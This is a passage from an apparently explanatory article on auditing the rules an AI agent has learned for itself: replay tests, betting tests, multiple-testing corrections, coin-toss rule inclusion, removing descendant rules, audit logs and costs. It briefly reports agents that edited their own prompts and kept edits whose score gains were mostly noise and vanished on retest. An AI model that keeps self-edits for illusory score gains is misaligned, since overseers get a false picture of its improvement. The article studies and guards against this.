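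The right bet size depends on the effect. If 20% of tasks succeed only without the rule and 10% only with it, an auditor who bets half the stake each time needs about 254 tasks on average to reach 20. Betting a third reduces this to about 176. If more tasks change outcome by chance, as in the SkillGen example, an auditor testing for a 10-point harm wins too small a share of the bets, and betting half the stake tends to shrink it.

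### Testing many rules at once

With a power of 80%, the replay test should catch about four of the five flagged harmful rules. At the 5% significance level, a harmless rule has a 2.5% chance of looking harmful and a 2.5% chance of looking helpful. The chance that at least one of the eight harmless rules tested looks harmful is 1 − 0.975⁸, or 18%. If all 54 harmless rules were tested, it would be 75%.

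The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 13 tests, this raises the number of runs by about 77%. This correction makes sense when an agent decides which new rules to adopt, because every false discovery then stays in the library. ZayxShawn let small models edit their own prompts and keep any edit that raised the score on 40 questions. Between 30% and 42% of the accepted edits brought no real improvement, although each run also contained one edit that brought a large one. The betting test accepted only that edit and used about 18% fewer evaluations. A version with a correction for many tests was so strict that it sometimes missed the edit.

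Mistakes have different consequences in an audit of existing rules. Deleting a useless rule because it was mistaken for a harmful one does almost no damage, and a useful rule will seldom look harmful, so the auditor can keep the 5% level. A mistake matters more if the rule's descendants are deleted too, and a second test is then worth running.

### Testing rules together

After the replay tests, the library has 56 rules, including the corrected one about refunds. One of the 56 is a harmful rule that the tests missed. Some pairs of rules may also conflict.

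The auditor could remove rules in blocks. If removing a block of eight raises success, the auditor can find the harmful rule by halving the block three times, which takes four tests in total instead of eight. But this method can miss a rule that lowers success by 10 points if the same block contains two useful rules that each raise it by 5, because removing all three changes nothing.

Another way is to toss a coin for every rule before each run and give the agent only the rules that get heads. After 770 runs, each rule has been present in about 385 and absent from about 385. The auditor gets roughly the precision of the original replay test for all 56 rules, with only as many runs as that test needs for one. However, this method measures each rule's effect in a library half the normal size, where a conflict with another rule arises only half as often. It also works well only for rules that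 apply to most tasks. A rule that applies to one task in ten would get about 77 relevant runs, and the estimate of its effect would have a standard error of about 11 points, similar to that of the 14-task test.

The same 770 runs also provide some evidence about conflicts between rules. Any two rules are present together in about 193 runs, and the standard error for their joint effect is about 7 points, twice that for a single rule. But 56 rules form 1,540 pairs, and testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 77 false alarms. The auditor should therefore choose in advance which pairs to test, such as a rule to save drafts and a rule to clear drafts before leaving a page.

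If the remaining harmful rule applies widely, this test has an 80% chance of detecting it. The test will also wrongly flag about 1.4 of the other 55 rules on average, so the auditor repeats the paired test on each flagged rule. Retesting two rules takes another 912 runs.

### Removing rules with their descendants

Suppose the tests have condemned five rules, and the lineage record lists 11 descendants. Since many of these may be sound, the auditor switches them off without deleting them, then compares four libraries on the tasks kept for the final check:

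- the frozen library
- the library without the five rules
- the library without the five rules and their 11 descendants
- the library without the five rules and 11 others chosen at random

The last of these shows whether a shorter prompt would have helped as much. At 228 tasks each, the comparison takes 912 runs. If the agent does worse without the descendants than with them, some of them were useful, and the auditor can restore and test them one by one. The refund rule needs different treatment because the auditor corrected it. A search for "$100" finds the rules that repeat the old limit.

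The tasks have to be new because the auditor chose the deletions by their test scores, and good scores are partly luck. Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated 16 series of accepted edits. The agents had gained 6.9 to 9.0 points according to the scores used to accept the edits. When the researchers ran every version eight more times on the same tasks, the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

The auditor also marks the old runs in the trajectory store, so that later distillation doesn't treat them as evidence for the deleted rules.

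### Decisions and the log

The auditor decides whether to keep, rewrite, switch off or delete each rule, and should also be able to postpone the decision. Zhang and colleagues leave a skill alone if there is little evidence about it, and change it only when even an optimistic estimate of its reliability is too low. Of the 37 edits their system made, 33 raised the score on held-out tasks.

Moll and colleagues store a short record with every rule, including its version, the action that created it and its test score. An audit log needs a little more:

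| Entry | Date-filter rule |
|---|---|
| Label | Unsupported |
| Independent source runs | 1 |
| Replay, 228 tasks | 137 successes with the rule, 139 without |
| Difference, 95% interval | −0.9 points (−8.0 to +6.2) |
| Extra steps per export | 3 |
| Decision | Delete, and keep the timeout as a note |

The interval is too wide to prove that the rule is harmless, but the extra steps are reason enough to delete it. Measures of behaviour, such as the number of steps, are often much less noisy than success rates. In a preliminary analysis, Zeng and colleagues found 13 to 57 times less noise in one check of how agents ran their verification commands than in pass-or-fail results. Measuring behaviour shows whether the agent follows a rule, but a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the agent solves more tasks.

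### What each step costs

| Step | Cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | A copy | Changes during the audit | Changes to the site afterwards |
| Lineage | A log | Confirmations that are not independent | Derivations that nobody recorded |
| Classify | 60 model calls, plus 80 to check the classifier | Claims without evidence | Facts that have gone out of date |
| Rank | A few page visits | Rare but expensive mistakes | New rules with no record of use |
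| Replay | 5,928 runs | Single rules that cost 10 points or more | Small effects, conflicts, flaws in the grader |
| Test together | 1,682 runs | Harmful rules that passed earlier steps, some conflicts | Rules that apply to few tasks |
| Remove descendants | 912 runs | Errors that later rules inherited | Copies without a recorded link |
| Decide and log | A reviewer's time | Repeats of an old mistake | Anything the tests missed |

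Testing also uses most of the model calls in real systems such as GRASP, where it accounts for 411 of the 534 calls per batch. The invented audit takes 8,522 runs, which cost $852 at 10 cents each. If most of the rules apply to most tasks, the auditor can start with the coin-toss design on all 60 and replay only the suspect rules. That would take about 3,600 runs but would reveal little about narrow rules, such as the one on refunds.

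Whether the full audit is worth $852 depends on what a failure costs. If the agent uses each of the six harmful rules 100 times a month, those rules cause about 60 extra failures a month. At $1 per failure, the audit pays for itself in 14 months. At $20, it does so in about three weeks.
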